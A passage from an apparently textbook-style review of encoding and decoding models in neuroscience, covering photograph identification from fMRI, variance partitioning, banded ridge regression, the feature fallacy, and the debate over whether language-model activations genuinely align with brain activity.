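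Accuracy fell slowly as the number of candidate photographs grew, and for the first person it was still 82 per cent with 1,000 to choose from. The models also stayed accurate over time. About two months after the main experiment, they identified 99 of 120 new photographs for the same person, and after 14 months they identified all 12 in a smaller set.

A classifier trained on the 1,750 photographs could not have identified new photographs directly, because it would have had no examples of responses to them. Kay and colleagues extended this approach by finding the training photograph with the most similar response, then choosing the test photograph that looked most like it. With the better of two similarity measures, this method was correct only 5 to 6 per cent of the time. An encoding model can predict the response to any photograph from its features, so the candidates can include pictures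 that no one in the experiment has seen.

However, high identification accuracy is easier to achieve than it seems. The prediction for the right photograph only has to be closer to the measured pattern than the predictions for the other photographs, and errors in single voxels partly cancel across 500 voxels. A much cruder description of the images can also do well. V1, V2 and V3 are laid out like maps of the visual field, so the researchers tested a model that used only brightness and contrast in the part of the image each voxel responds to. Averaged over the two people, it identified 55 per cent of the 120 photographs, compared with 82 per cent for the Gabor model.

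The difference between the two models is clearer with more candidate photographs. By extrapolation, the cruder model's accuracy would fall to 10 per cent with about 126,000 photographs, and the Gabor model's with about 3 billion. These figures depend on the shape of a fitted curve, although the researchers confirmed that the method was accurate for six million photographs. In further tests, orientation and stripe width both improved identification, but stripe width improved it more.

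Researchers fit encoding models to each person separately, and the review *From Contrasts to Representations* (2026) treats each participant as an independent replication. The experiment therefore succeeded twice, once in each participant. Two people would be a very small sample for an experiment that averages over participants, and they are too few to measure how much people vary.

### Scenes and word meanings

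If Gabor wavelets describe the later visual areas badly, another feature set may describe them better. Naselaris, Prenger and colleagues (2009) tested this in *Bayesian reconstruction of natural images from human brain activity* by reanalysing Kay and colleagues' data. They fitted two models to every voxel, one with Gabor wavelets as features and one with labels for the kind of scene in each photograph.

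The two models predicted activity about equally well but in different voxels, the Gabor model in early visual areas and the semantic model in later ones. Naselaris and colleagues found that scene category alone explained much of the variance in responses in the later areas. Neither model did well in a third group of voxels.

Researchers can directly compare an encoding model based on scene categories with one based on contrast energy, because both predict the activity of the same voxel, so their scores are on the same scale. This comparison would be hard to make with decoders. The score for a decoder of scene categories is a percentage of correct answers, while the score for a decoder of contrast energy would be something like a correlation, and there is no obvious way to say whether 80 per cent correct is better than a correlation of 0.6.

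*Contrastive learning to fine-tune feature extraction models for the visual cortex* (Mulrooney, Li and Brockmeier, 2026) describes a study that compared three sets of features: the strength of different spatial patterns in an image, the distance of objects from the viewer, and the objects' categories. The spatial patterns predicted activity in V1 better than the categories did, while the categories were better at predicting activity in several later areas.

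Features can be properties that are not visible in the stimulus, such as the meaning of a word. In 2008 Tom Mitchell and colleagues showed people labelled drawings of everyday objects and used the meaning of each object's name to predict activity across the whole brain. They measured meaning by how often the name appears near each of 25 common verbs in written text. The name of a food, for example, should often appear near "eat". This gave 25 numbers for each noun, which the fitted weights turned into a predicted response for each voxel. According to Naselaris and colleagues, the predictions were accurate in several brain areas.

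Because the features come from text, the model can predict the brain's response to a noun for which there are no recordings. Mitchell and colleagues used it to identify arbitrary nouns, much as Kay and colleagues identified photographs. The result is evidence that how people use words in writing is related to how their brains respond to the meanings. It doesn't show that the brain represents nouns using these 25 verbs, because another measure of meaning might predict the same activity.

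### Dividing explained variance between feature sets

Two feature sets can both predict a voxel's responses because they overlap. Photographs of beaches, for example, tend to contain long horizontal edges, so a model based on edges and a model based on scene categories can partly explain the same responses. *Variance partitioning* measures the overlap. The researcher fits three models, one with each feature set and one with both, and compares their R² on held-out data.

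Suppose R² is 0.30 for set 1, 0.25 for set 2 and 0.35 for both. Then

unique to set 1 = 0.35 − 0.25 = 0.10

unique to set 2 = 0.35 − 0.30 = 0.05

shared = 0.30 + 0.25 − 0.35 = 0.20

The remaining 0.65 is noise or variation that neither set explains. Most of the variance that either set explains is also explained by the other, so the separate models' results aren't enough to conclude that both kinds of feature matter much to this voxel. We can't tell from these data whether the voxel's activity depends on the first set, the second, or some third property correlated with both. Only the variance unique to each set favours one over the other, and it is small.

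The size of the shared part depends on the stimuli as well as the brain. If the researcher added photographs in which edges and scene categories varied independently, the shared part would shrink and the unique parts could grow.

The formula can give a negative value for the shared part. Suppose two features each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and a voxel's activity is exactly the first minus the second. Either feature alone explains 10 per cent of the variance, but together they explain all of it, so the formula gives 0.10 + 0.10 − 1 = −0.80. Variance cannot be negative, so this result shows only that the features explain much more together than the sum of what each explains alone.

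### Separate penalties for separate feature sets

Variance partitioning also gives wrong results if the combined model is badly fitted. If overfitting in the example lowered the combined R² from 0.35 to 0.29, the part unique to set 2 would come out as −0.01. Ordinary ridge regression makes this likely when the two sets differ greatly in size or usefulness, because it applies the same λ to every weight.

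Suppose a voxel responds to scene categories and not to edges, and the model contains 20 category features and 2,728 Gabor features. A strong penalty would suppress the useless Gabor weights but would shrink the useful category weights too. A weak penalty would preserve the category weights and let the Gabor weights fit noise. *Banded ridge regression* gives each set its own penalty and minimises

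‖A − F₁B₁ − F₂B₂‖² + λ₁‖B₁‖² + λ₂‖B₂‖²

for each voxel. In the simplest case, where no features are correlated and the squared values of each add up to 100, ridge regression multiplies every least-squares weight by 100/(100 + λ). With a penalty of 900 for the Gabor features and 10 for the categories, the Gabor weights shrink to 10 per cent of their size while the category weights keep 91 per cent. Cross-validation chooses both penalties, so the researcher doesn't have to know in advance which set is useful.

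Dupré la Tour, Eickenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Feature-space selection with banded ridge regression*, describe the effect as a form of selection, since a large enough penalty effectively removes a feature set from the model. They also propose a way to divide the combined model's explained variance among its feature sets. The tutorial *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework* applies this approach to films, using one feature set for motion on the screen and another for the kinds of object in view, labelled with WordNet, a database of word meanings.

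This selection makes the results harder to interpret. Dupré la Tour and colleagues point out that banded ridge regression can ignore redundant feature sets as well as useless ones. If two sets predict a voxel almost equally well, the model may rely on one and give the other almost no weight. A set with a contribution near zero therefore adds little to the others, but it may still predict the voxel on its own, which the researcher can check by fitting it alone.

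Banded ridge regression has become common where stimuli are complex. *The cortical representation of language timescales is shared between reading and listening* (2024) fitted ten feature sets together. Eight described language at different timescales, and the other two described sounds and on-screen movement, to account for responses that the model might otherwise attribute to language. *Neural encoding of biomechanically (im)possible human movements in occipitotemporal cortex* (2025) combined three sets and divided the explained variance among them. In each round, it fitted the model to responses to 80 stimuli and tested it on responses to 40 others.

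### Learning the features from brain data

In all these experiments, the researchers chose φ and fitted only the weights to brain recordings. Many researchers now take their features from a layer of an artificial network trained to recognise objects. Mulrooney and colleagues also adjusted the network itself to fit brain responses. They used the Natural Scenes Dataset, which contains fMRI responses from eight people who each saw about 9,000 to 10,000 photographs, most of them three times.

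They started with AlexNet, an image-recognition network, and trained 280 copies of it, one for each visual region in each hemisphere of each person's brain. Training made a copy's features for a photograph more similar to the region's response to that photograph than to its responses to other photographs. The rest was conventional. They reduced one layer's activations to 1,000 numbers per image and used ridge regression with a separate penalty for each voxel.

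The adjusted features predicted responses to held-out photographs better than the original ones, especially in areas V1 to V4. The researchers also used features from networks adjusted to one person's early visual areas to predict responses from nine people in another data set. The correlation between predicted and measured responses improved for all nine, by 8.1 per cent on average, enough to raise a correlation of 0.30 to about 0.32. The improvement is modest, but it is good evidence that the adjustment captured something about early visual areas in general and not just one person's recordings.

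The adjusted networks predicted better but didn't offer a clear hypothesis. A Gabor wavelet has an orientation, a size and a position, so if a model based on Gabor wavelets succeeds, researchers can say which image properties it used. The features of an adjusted network have no such description. Mulrooney and colleagues looked for indirect clues, for example by testing how well the networks could still classify images. All the adjusted networks classified images less well than before, and those for early visual areas declined the most. This fits the view that early areas respond to properties less closely tied to object categories, but it doesn't identify those properties.

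### What remains unexplained

A probe's score doesn't show how much the activity contains besides the probed feature. An encoding model predicts the whole response of each voxel or unit, so its errors show how much the chosen features leave out. In the earlier example, where ten of 768 units were informative, the probe was always right, but the encoding model left almost 99 per cent of the variance unexplained. The stimuli whose responses the model predicts worst may also suggest what feature is missing.

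Naselaris and colleagues' main argument for encoding models is that they can, in principle, provide a complete functional description of a region, meaning a list of all the features it represents. Researchers can keep adding and comparing feature sets until a model reaches the noise ceiling, when no stimulus-related variance is left for another feature to explain. Decoding has no such end point, because however many features researchers decode perfectly, there may always be another that they haven't tried.

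The argument is sound about the amount of variance, but reaching the ceiling would not show which features the region represents, because two different feature sets could both reach it. Treating good prediction as proof that the region represents one particular set is known as the feature fallacy. The ceiling also applies only to the stimuli in the experiment. A model that explains all the responses to greyscale photographs could still fail to predict responses to colour or movement.

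A low R² is also weak evidence against a feature. The ten units in the example represent grammatical category if later layers rely on them, even if they account for little of the variance. Decoding is better for finding such information. Naselaris and colleagues add that a decoder's output can be compared directly with behaviour, for instance by checking whether the decoder confuses the same scenes as the person does. An encoding model predicts a pattern of activity, so relating its output to behaviour requires another model. They therefore recommend using both methods, starting with the encoding model, because it is much easier to derive a decoder from an encoding model than the reverse.

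## Why an encoding model can succeed for the wrong reason

An encoding model can predict a region's activity well even if the region does not represent the model's features, because many other sets of features would have given exactly the same predictions. In 2018, Jörn Diedrichsen named the mistake of inferring representation from good prediction the *feature fallacy*, and Kriegeskorte and Douglas consider it somewhat persistent in neuroscience.

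### Two descriptions with the same predictions

Suppose one researcher describes photographs by the strength of their horizontal edges, f₁, and of their vertical edges, f₂. A second researcher describes the same photographs by

g₁ = (f₁ + f₂)/√2

g₂ = (f₁ − f₂)/√2

so that g₁ is the overall strength of the edges and g₂ is the balance between the two orientations. The first researcher thinks that the brain represents each orientation separately. The second thinks that it represents how much edge there is and which way the edges lean.

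If the first researcher's fitted model for a voxel is 3f₁ + f₂, the second can get the same predictions from 2.83g₁ + 1.41g₂. For a photograph with f₁ = 2 and f₂ = 1, g₁ is 2.12 and g₂ is 0.71, and both models predict an activity of 7.

Ridge regression, which also penalises the sum of the squared weights, does not favour either pair of features. Any weights for the first pair have a counterpart for the second with the same errors and the same penalty. For example, weights of 3 and 1 for one pair correspond to 2.83 and 1.41 for the other, and the squares sum to 10 in both cases, apart from rounding. The two fitted models therefore make the same predictions for every photograph, including new ones, so no amount of held-out data can favour either pair.

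### What a penalty can settle

Without a penalty, a model with features f₁ and 10f₂ makes the same least-squares predictions as one with f₁ and f₂, because the weight on the second feature becomes ten times smaller. With ridge regression, the predictions generally differ. The smaller weight adds only a hundredth as much to the penalty, so the fit shrinks f₂'s contribution less. If the rescaled model predicts held-out data better, that is some evidence that f₂ matters more to the activity than the original scaling implied.

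The ridge predictions for new stimuli show exactly what a penalty leaves open. They can take the form

Â_new = F_new Fᵀ(FFᵀ + λI)⁻¹A

where F and A come from the training stimuli and F_new contains the features of the new ones. The features appear only in the products F_new Fᵀ and FFᵀ, which have one entry for each pair of stimuli. To get an entry, multiply the two stimuli's values on each feature and add up the results. Two feature sets that give the same entries for all pairs always make the same predictions. They don't even need to have the same number of features, since two copies of f₁/√2 have the same effect as one copy of f₁.

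Kriegeskorte and Douglas explain the ambiguity in terms of probability. Ridge regression amounts to assuming that the weights come from a normal distribution centred on zero, with the same variance for every feature. Under that assumption, a feature set makes some patterns of response across the stimuli more likely than others, but different feature sets can imply the same probabilities. Suppose f₁ and f₂ are uncorrelated and have variances of 4 and 1. Then g₁ and g₂ both have a variance of 2.5, and their correlation is 0.6. Both pairs imply the same probabilities, so a ridge model's success can't show whether a region has two independent features of unequal strength or two correlated features of equal strength.

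Other penalties reduce the ambiguity further, but only by adding assumptions. Banded ridge regression can favour one set of features over another, but the features within each set can still be mixed in the same way. A penalty on the absolute values of the weights would favour f₁ and f₂ in the example, because 3 + 1 is less than 2.83 + 1.41. Better predictions from one pair would then be evidence for that pair, provided that a voxel's activity depends on only a few features, which is doubtful for a signal that averages over tens of thousands of neurons.

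### Representational similarity analysis and pattern component modelling

Two other methods compare a model with the brain without comparing individual features. Both use the second-moment matrix G = FFᵀ, a table of products for pairs of stimuli. The corresponding table for the brain is AAᵀ.

*Pattern component modelling* uses G to predict how responses to the stimuli should vary across a region's voxels, and calculates how probable the measured activity is under that prediction. *Representational similarity analysis* converts G into distances between stimuli:

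d²ᵢⱼ = Gᵢᵢ + Gⱼⱼ − 2Gᵢⱼ

Suppose two features have the values (3, 1) for a cat, (2, 1) for a dog and (0, 3) for a house. The squared distance between cat and dog is (3 − 2)² + (1 − 1)² = 1, while the squared distance is 13 between cat and house and 8 between dog and house. The model therefore predicts that cats and dogs evoke similar patterns of brain activity and that houses evoke a very different one. The researcher calculates the same distances from the brain's responses and compares the two sets of distances.

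Replacing f₁ and f₂ with g₁ and g₂ leaves G, and therefore every distance, unchanged, so neither method can determine which of the two pairs a region represents. The predictions of ridge encoding models also depend on the features through G, and Kriegeskorte and Douglas treat all three methods as tests of the geometry of a region's responses.

The methods differ in how much they let the researcher adjust a model to fit the brain. In its basic form, representational similarity analysis uses the model's distances unchanged. An encoding model fits separate weights for every voxel, so it can succeed even if the region emphasises the features in quite different proportions from the model. A compromise is to fit one weight per feature for the whole region. Encoding models are convenient for mapping the cortex voxel by voxel, while representational similarity analysis needs less training data and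 can account for noise that voxels share. Pattern component modelling can distinguish models better, but relies on stronger assumptions.

### Why beating chance is weak evidence

Even apart from the choice between equivalent features, a model that predicts activity significantly better than chance may be a bad account of what the region does. The *single-model-significance fallacy* is to infer from such a result that the model is a good account. In the photograph experiment by Kay and colleagues, a model that used only local brightness and contrast did far better than guessing, but the Gabor model did much better still. Without that comparison, the first model would have looked like a success.

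With enough data, almost any feature related to the stimulus will pass a significance test. For example, with 10,000 independent test responses, a correlation of 0.02 between predicted and measured activity is significant at the usual 5 per cent level, even though the model explains only 0.04 per cent of the variance (R² = 0.0004).

The remedy is to test several models on the same data and compare their scores with one another and with the noise ceiling. Suppose the ceiling is an R² of 0.40, and three models score 0.05, 0.22 and 0.25. All three may beat chance, but the first misses most of the variance a model could explain. If the second uses only brightness and the third is based on a theory of object recognition, most of the third model's score is not evidence for the theory, because the brightness model scores almost as well. The researcher also has to test whether the third model's advantage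 of 0.03 is larger than expected by chance. Even the third model falls 0.15 short of the ceiling, so it leaves some of the explainable variance unexplained.

Models with equal scores may still differ on a stricter test. *Only Brains Align with Brains* tested whether models that match one region of the human visual cortex also have the right pattern of similarity to other regions. These patterns were highly stable from person to person, but even top-ranked models often failed to reproduce them. Models that seemed equally good for a single region differed sharply on this test.

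### Correlated features in images and speech

Features that researchers want to separate tend to occur together in natural stimuli, as edges and scene categories do in photographs. In speech, the number of words per second rises with the number of speech sounds per second when people talk faster. An encoding model can therefore predict a brain region's activity using a feature that the region doesn't represent. As with probes, testing on held-out stimuli of the same kind doesn't expose the mistake.

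This problem particularly affects maps of feature selectivity, in which researchers colour each voxel by its fitted weights. Suppose a voxel responds only to word rate, with a weight of 1 and no noise. Suppose also that word rate correlates at 0.8 with how emotional the speech is. A model that includes only emotion would explain 64 per cent of the variance, so the map would show the voxel as selective for emotion.

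Adding word rate to the model helps, but if word rate and emotion are correlated, ridge regression still gives emotion some weight in a voxel that responds only to word rate. Suppose the correlation is 0.8, the true weight on word rate is 1, and each feature's squared values add up to 100. With λ = 100, the estimated weights are 0.40 for word rate and 0.24 for emotion. With λ = 10, they are 0.81 and 0.14. Noisier voxels need a larger λ, so two voxels with the same selectivity can look different on the map.

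Kriegeskorte and Douglas add that researchers usually choose which voxels to display by how well the model fits them, but do not account for this selection when they interpret the weights. Influential studies have dealt with these problems by collecting a lot of data from each person, restricting formal tests to the model's overall explained variance, and treating the displayed colours as exploratory.

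Researchers can also include the unwanted features in the model. Nastase (2025), in *Open reviews*, points out that many fMRI studies of language have done so since 2016. His own group gives word rate, speech sounds and silences their own penalty in a banded ridge model, and credits the features of interest only with the additional variance they explain. But a region may represent something that varies with word rate, and this method attributes the shared variance to word rate.

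### Language models as predictors of brain activity

Encoding models that use a language model's activations as features often predict brain activity better than those that use older descriptions of language. Researchers disagree about why, and all of these problems have come up in that dispute.

In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 models on three existing sets of brain recordings, in what became the most cited study of this kind. In the first set, people read short passages in an fMRI scanner, one sentence at a time. In the second, five people with electrodes on their brains read 52 sentences word by word. In the third, five people listened to eight stories in a scanner.

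The best model was GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer transformer trained to predict the next word. On one set of recordings it reached the noise ceiling. Models that were better at predicting the next word were also better at predicting brain activity. Schrimpf and colleagues took these results as evidence that prediction shapes how people understand language. They also found that transformers with random weights predicted brain activity surprisingly well, and suggested that the transformer's design might itself make a network more like the brain.

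Unlike many encoding studies, this one compared dozens of models and used a noise ceiling. But models that predict words well differ from the rest in many other ways, so the comparison alone can't show that word prediction is what they share with the brain.

### Does the brain predict the next word?

Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, tested an alternative explanation. To predict words, a model has to learn about grammar, topics and much else, and such widely useful features might predict brain activity whether or not the brain itself is trying to predict words.

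They used fMRI recordings from five people who had each listened to about five hours of podcast stories. As features they took 97 *representations*, the lists of numbers that language-processing networks produce. Most came from layers of language models, and others from networks for translation or tasks such as labelling parts of speech. For each representation, they measured how well it predicted brain activity and how well a linear map could predict the next word from it. The correlation between the two scores was 0.85, which confirmed the pattern that Schrimpf and colleagues had reported.

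They then measured how general each representation was by extracting 20 numbers that captured what it had in common with a simple description of the words, and testing how well these numbers predicted the other 96 representations. A representation's generality had a correlation of 0.86 with how well it predicted brain activity. They also measured how well each representation predicted the activations of a network that translates English into German. This had a correlation of 0.78 with how well it predicted brain activity, although none of the listeners spoke fluent German. If the first correlation showed that the brain works by prediction, this one would show that English speakers understand English by translating it into German.

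The German example is a convincing objection to inferring causation from such correlations. As Antonello and Huth accept, it also applies to the alternative explanation, generality. The correlation for generality was not significantly higher than the one for word prediction, so the data don't favour either explanation.

Their second test compared the layers of one model. In GPT-2 Small, which has twelve layers, the next word becomes easier to predict almost all the way to the last layer. But predictions of brain responses from the GPT-2 models were best 60 to 80 per cent of the way through and then got steeply worse. Antonello and Huth used variance partitioning to check whether the last layer of GPT-2 Small explained anything that the ninth did not, and found no significant additional variance anywhere in the cortex. If some region represented predictions of the next word, they argue, the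 last layer should have explained additional variance there.

This is evidence against a simple version of predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its input. In that version, brain activity resembles the model's final prediction. The evidence against other versions is weaker. The ninth layer also contains information about the next word, so some of the variance that both layers explain could still reflect prediction. The brain might also predict meanings instead of words, or predict too quickly for fMRI to detect. Antonello and Huth acknowledge these possibilities, but ask supporters of the theory to specify what measurement could then count against it. They conclude that encoding models do not currently support predictive coding, but they don't claim to have refuted it.

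Other researchers tested for prediction more directly by adding information about words the person had not yet heard to their encoding models. Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2023), in *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain*, used fMRI recordings from 304 people and argued that features of upcoming words improve predictions of brain activity. But neighbouring words are correlated. If "peanut" often comes before "butter", the features of "butter" help to predict the response to "peanut" even in a brain that does not predict upcoming words. Antonello (2026), in *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?*, discusses work by Schönmann and colleagues, who found that such correlations can explain the apparent signs of upcoming words in the brain activity of people listening to natural speech.

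### Shuffled data

A separate criticism is that Schrimpf and colleagues used *shuffled splits*, which randomly assign individual sentences or moments to the training or test data. The third sentence of a passage can then be in the test data while the second and fourth are in the training data.

This matters because brain activity measured at one moment resembles activity measured shortly before and after, partly for reasons unrelated to the stimulus. Suppose a slow drift raises a voxel's activity by 0.5 throughout one passage. A model trained on three of the passage's sentences can predict the extra 0.5 for the fourth if its features merely indicate that the sentences come from the same passage. A language model's activations contain this information, since sentences in a passage share a topic and the model processes each one with the earlier ones as context. *Contiguous splits* avoid the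 problem by holding out whole passages or stories.

Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, using a model that contains no information about language. They gave every time point its own feature, then blurred each feature over neighbouring time points in the same passage, sentence or story. The features describe only which time points were close together. With shuffled splits, this model predicted the passage data better than GPT-2 XL did.

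To find out whether the two models explained the same variance, the researchers calculated the share of GPT-2 XL's score that a baseline could account for:

share = 1 − (R²(both) − R²(baseline)) / R²(GPT-2 XL)

If GPT-2 XL scores 0.10, the baseline scores 0.08 and the two together score 0.11, then GPT-2 XL adds 0.03 to the baseline. The baseline accounts for the other 0.07 of GPT-2 XL's score, or 70 per cent. In the two experiments that produced the passage recordings, the model of time alone accounted for 82 per cent and 63 per cent of GPT-2 XL's score.

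Shuffling also changed which layers of GPT-2 XL scored highest, from the middle layers with contiguous splits to the early and late layers with shuffled ones. Across layers, the scores from the two kinds of split were negatively correlated (−0.93 in one experiment and −0.76 in the other). Shuffled splits can therefore lead to the wrong conclusion about which layer is most like the brain.

*Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) extended the analysis to 44 models and all three sets of recordings. With contiguous splits, transformers that read only from left to right, like GPT-2, no longer consistently predicted brain activity better than other language models. How well a model predicted the next word still correlated with how well it predicted brain activity, but only if the comparison included models that give each word the same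 list of numbers in every context. Among models that use context, the correlation was not significant on any of the three sets.

The way researchers combined the tokens in a sentence had also favoured GPT-2. A language model produces a list of numbers for each token, but the passage data have one brain response per sentence, so many researchers use only the last token's list. With this method and contiguous splits, 51 per cent of comparisons on the passage data significantly favoured a left-to-right transformer over one that reads in both directions. When Hadidi and colleagues averaged or summed the lists for all the tokens in a sentence, fewer than 10 per cent did.

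### Word position and word rate

Contiguous splits don't remove every confound. Feghhi and colleagues compared GPT-2 XL with simple features of the passages. They started with each sentence's length and position in the passage, then added a fixed vector for each word, and then features for word senses and grammatical structure. Most of the R² values below come from the best combination of these features.

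| Features | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL alone | 0.0315 | 0.0371 |
| Sentence length and position | 0.0134 | 0.0314 |
| The same, with fixed word features | 0.0248 | 0.0395 |
| The same, with word senses and grammar | 0.0268 | 0.0425 |
| The same, with GPT-2 XL | 0.0319 | 0.0449 |

In the second experiment, length, position and fixed word features were enough to beat GPT-2 XL. In the first, adding GPT-2 XL to the best simpler model still raised the score by about a fifth, from 0.0268 to 0.0319. So most of GPT-2 XL's success on these data doesn't require processing context, though some of it may.

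Length and position also explain the success of untrained transformers. GPT-2 XL adds a distinct list of numbers to the input for each position in the text, so sentences in the same position have similar activations even when all the weights are random. One of its internal steps also gives the activations an average above zero, so adding them up over a sentence produces larger totals for longer sentences. In the passage data, length and position accounted for at least 98 per cent of the untrained model's score. This removes the main reason to think, based on these recordings, that the transformer's design is like the brain.

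Hadidi and colleagues found much the same in the other recordings when they used position and word rate as the baseline. For the passages, they added GloVe, which gives each word a fixed list of numbers based on the words it tends to occur with. The first column of figures below is for the model based on time alone with shuffled splits, and the other two are for the new baseline with contiguous splits.

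| Recordings | Share of GPT-2 XL's score due to time alone | Share due to position, word rate and, for passages, GloVe | Where adding GPT-2 XL to the new baseline helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, fMRI | over 80% | over 85% | about 3.4% of voxels |
| Sentences, electrodes | over 50% | over 80% | about 4.7% of electrodes |
| Stories, fMRI | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | no regions |

These results don't show that the brain represents word position. Concluding that it does would repeat the feature fallacy, this time in favour of the simpler model. In the electrode recordings, activity at many sites rises from word to word as people build up the meaning of a sentence, so a model that only counts words can predict activity that actually reflects meaning. Hadidi and colleagues say they can't tell whether position itself, linguistic content that varies with position, or both explain the responses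 to passages and sentences. The results do show that these recordings are poorly suited to finding out which linguistic features make GPT-2 XL successful.

### The defenders' replies

Nastase reviewed the work in June 2025, when it was a preprint called *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains*. He agreed that shuffled splits had undermined core results of the 2021 study. He worried mainly that readers would dismiss encoding models of language altogether because of this. After checking papers he knew, he thought that most published studies had used contiguous splits or separate test stimuli.

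The published version supports him on this point. Hadidi and colleagues reviewed 28 studies that used other recordings and found shuffled splits in only one. They limit their conclusions to the three sets of recordings from the 2021 study and say the results do not imply that the whole field has failed.

Nastase also objected that these recordings are unusual. They come from few people and mostly use short, simple texts, which give a language model little context to use. The researchers had analysed only areas that respond more to sentences than to strings of made-up words. Such areas may respond strongly to all sentences, whereas an encoding model needs activity that differs between sentences. He pointed to studies with more data that did find a relation between how well a model predicts words and how well it predicts brain activity. One, by Caucheteux and King, used fMRI recordings from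 100 people and magnetic recordings from 95. Another, by Antonello and Huth, replicated the relation in order to criticise what others inferred from it.

This is a good reason to think the relation is real outside the disputed recordings. Hadidi and colleagues describe the evidence from elsewhere as mixed but leaning positive. In one study, the relation held within types of model but not across them. In another, brain prediction eventually stopped improving in step with word prediction during training. A larger data set can establish the correlation more firmly, but it doesn't address the objection that general linguistic features could produce it.

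*Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* addresses other doubts about the match between language models and fMRI responses. The match remained when the researchers greatly reduced the number of features, so it does not depend on having so many. It also appeared only for models trained on human language, so word position alone probably does not explain it, though knowledge of word meanings alone might.

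### The dispute in 2026

Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, drew the most negative conclusion. He reanalysed three sets of electrical and magnetic recordings and required a language model's features to beat both a simple baseline and the best of several controls. One control used the model's own features, shifted in time so they no longer matched the words. Another used random numbers that changed as gradually as the real features. The real features failed the test in all 414 comparisons. An artificial signal he added to simulated data passed, so the test could detect an effect.

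However, only 35 of the 414 comparisons had a positive correlation between predicted and measured activity before Jia applied any controls. The encoding models were mostly failing by ordinary standards, so the analysis is weak evidence about whether successful predictions would survive the controls. Taking the best of several controls also favours the controls, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be high by luck. Jia limits the result to the data he analysed.

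Brain prediction was much more successful in *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026), which used fMRI recordings of people listening to stories in Mandarin, English or French. In all three languages, transformers significantly predicted activity in a wide network of brain areas. The paper also tested two explanations for why some layers predict better than others: *surprisal*, a measure of how unexpected each word is, and how far a layer compresses its information. Neither reproduced the pattern across layers. The paper concludes that the match is more robust than people had thought but less informative about whether brains and language models perform the same computations.

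Some researchers now try to identify which parts of a language model's activity produce the match. *Back to the Feature* criticises the habit of summarising the match in a single score, and examines how individual dimensions contribute to predictions of electrode recordings. *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (2026) replaces the activations with the learned features of a sparse autoencoder and adds surprisal as a separate feature. It reports that the model's primary, general features, rather than its idiosyncratic ones, predict brain responses, which fits Antonello and Huth's explanation. But the feature fallacy still applies to the individual features, since a different decomposition of the same activations might predict brain responses equally well.

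*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) takes a more direct approach, training language models to predict brain activity badly while still predicting words well on the same text. These models did worse on tests of linguistic competence, especially in semantics and syntax, and the researchers conclude that alignment with the brain is crucial for strong linguistic performance. The result suggests that some features that predict brain activity also matter for language. It is weaker evidence that the brain and the model work in the same way, because removing generally useful linguistic features would make a model worse at both language tests and predicting brain activity.

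## How the two directions are related mathematically

Good predictions in either direction don't show which units or voxels matter, so researchers often look at the fitted weights. But a map of a decoder's weights can mislead them about where a system represents the feature. A unit with no information about the feature can have a large weight, as in the earlier example of two voxels with shared noise, and an informative unit can have a weight of zero.

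### Weights and patterns

Suppose a feature s is 1 for half of the stimuli and −1 for the other half, so its variance is 1. Two units have the activity

a₁ = s + n

a₂ = n

where n is random noise that also has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to s. A decoder with weights of 1 and −1 computes a₁ − a₂ = s and is right every time. The two weights are equally large, although a₂ only serves to remove the noise from a₁.

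Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, showed how to convert such weights into a *pattern*. A weight says how the decoder uses a unit, while a pattern says how the unit's activity changes with the feature. To find the pattern, take the decoder's output, ŝ, and work out how much each unit's activity changes on average when ŝ rises by 1. For unit i, the best linear estimate is Cov(aᵢ, ŝ) / Var(ŝ), where the covariance, Cov, measures how far two quantities vary together. Since ŝ is a weighted sum of the units' activity,

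Cov(aᵢ, ŝ) = Σⱼ Cov(aᵢ, aⱼ)wⱼ

and for all the units at once

pattern = Cov(A)w / Var(ŝ)

where Cov(A) is the table of covariances between units. In the example, a₁ has a variance of 2, a₂ has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 1. The first entry of Cov(A)w is 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1, and the second is 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0. Var(ŝ) is 1, so the pattern is (1, 0), which correctly shows that only the first unit responds to s. The calculation amounts to fitting an encoding model whose only feature is the decoder's output.

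Whether a researcher needs the weights or the pattern depends on the purpose. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a surgeon who needs to know where a function originates in order to decide where to remove brain tissue. A map of weights could point the surgeon to tissue that only helps to cancel noise. For a device that only has to read a signal accurately, the weights matter. Work on a speech decoder can require both. *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* used linear classifiers to turn brain signals into sound, then converted their weights into patterns to see which areas of the cortex had contributed.

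The difference between weights and patterns is largest when units share most of their noise. If a₂ also has its own noise with variance 1, the best weights are 0.67 and −0.33. With variance 4, they are 0.56 and −0.11, and a map of the weights would be only slightly misleading.

### What the correction assumes

The formula models activity as the decoder's output multiplied by the pattern, plus noise uncorrelated with the output. With several features, it also requires that no output be a weighted sum of the others. The pattern relates activity to the decoder's output, which may differ from the feature. For instance, adding extra noise with a variance of 1 to a₂ changes the pattern from (1, 0) to (1.5, 0). The relative sizes of the entries are still right, but their scale changes because an imperfect decoder's output varies less than s does.

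Correlated features are a more serious problem. If the nouns in a data set are longer than the other words, a unit that responds only to word length will have a non-zero pattern for nouns. The correction accounts for noise that units share, but it can't separate a feature from other properties of the stimulus that are correlated with it.

A decoder can also give no weight to an informative unit. Kriegeskorte and Douglas describe two voxels that carry the same signal. A penalty on the absolute values of the weights favours decoders that use few voxels, so fitting may arbitrarily set one voxel's weight to zero. Suppose each voxel's activity is s plus its own noise with variance 0.5, and the decoder uses only the first voxel. The decoder's pattern is then (1, 0.67). The correction shows that the second voxel also responds, but makes it look less responsive than the first, although the two are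 equally informative.

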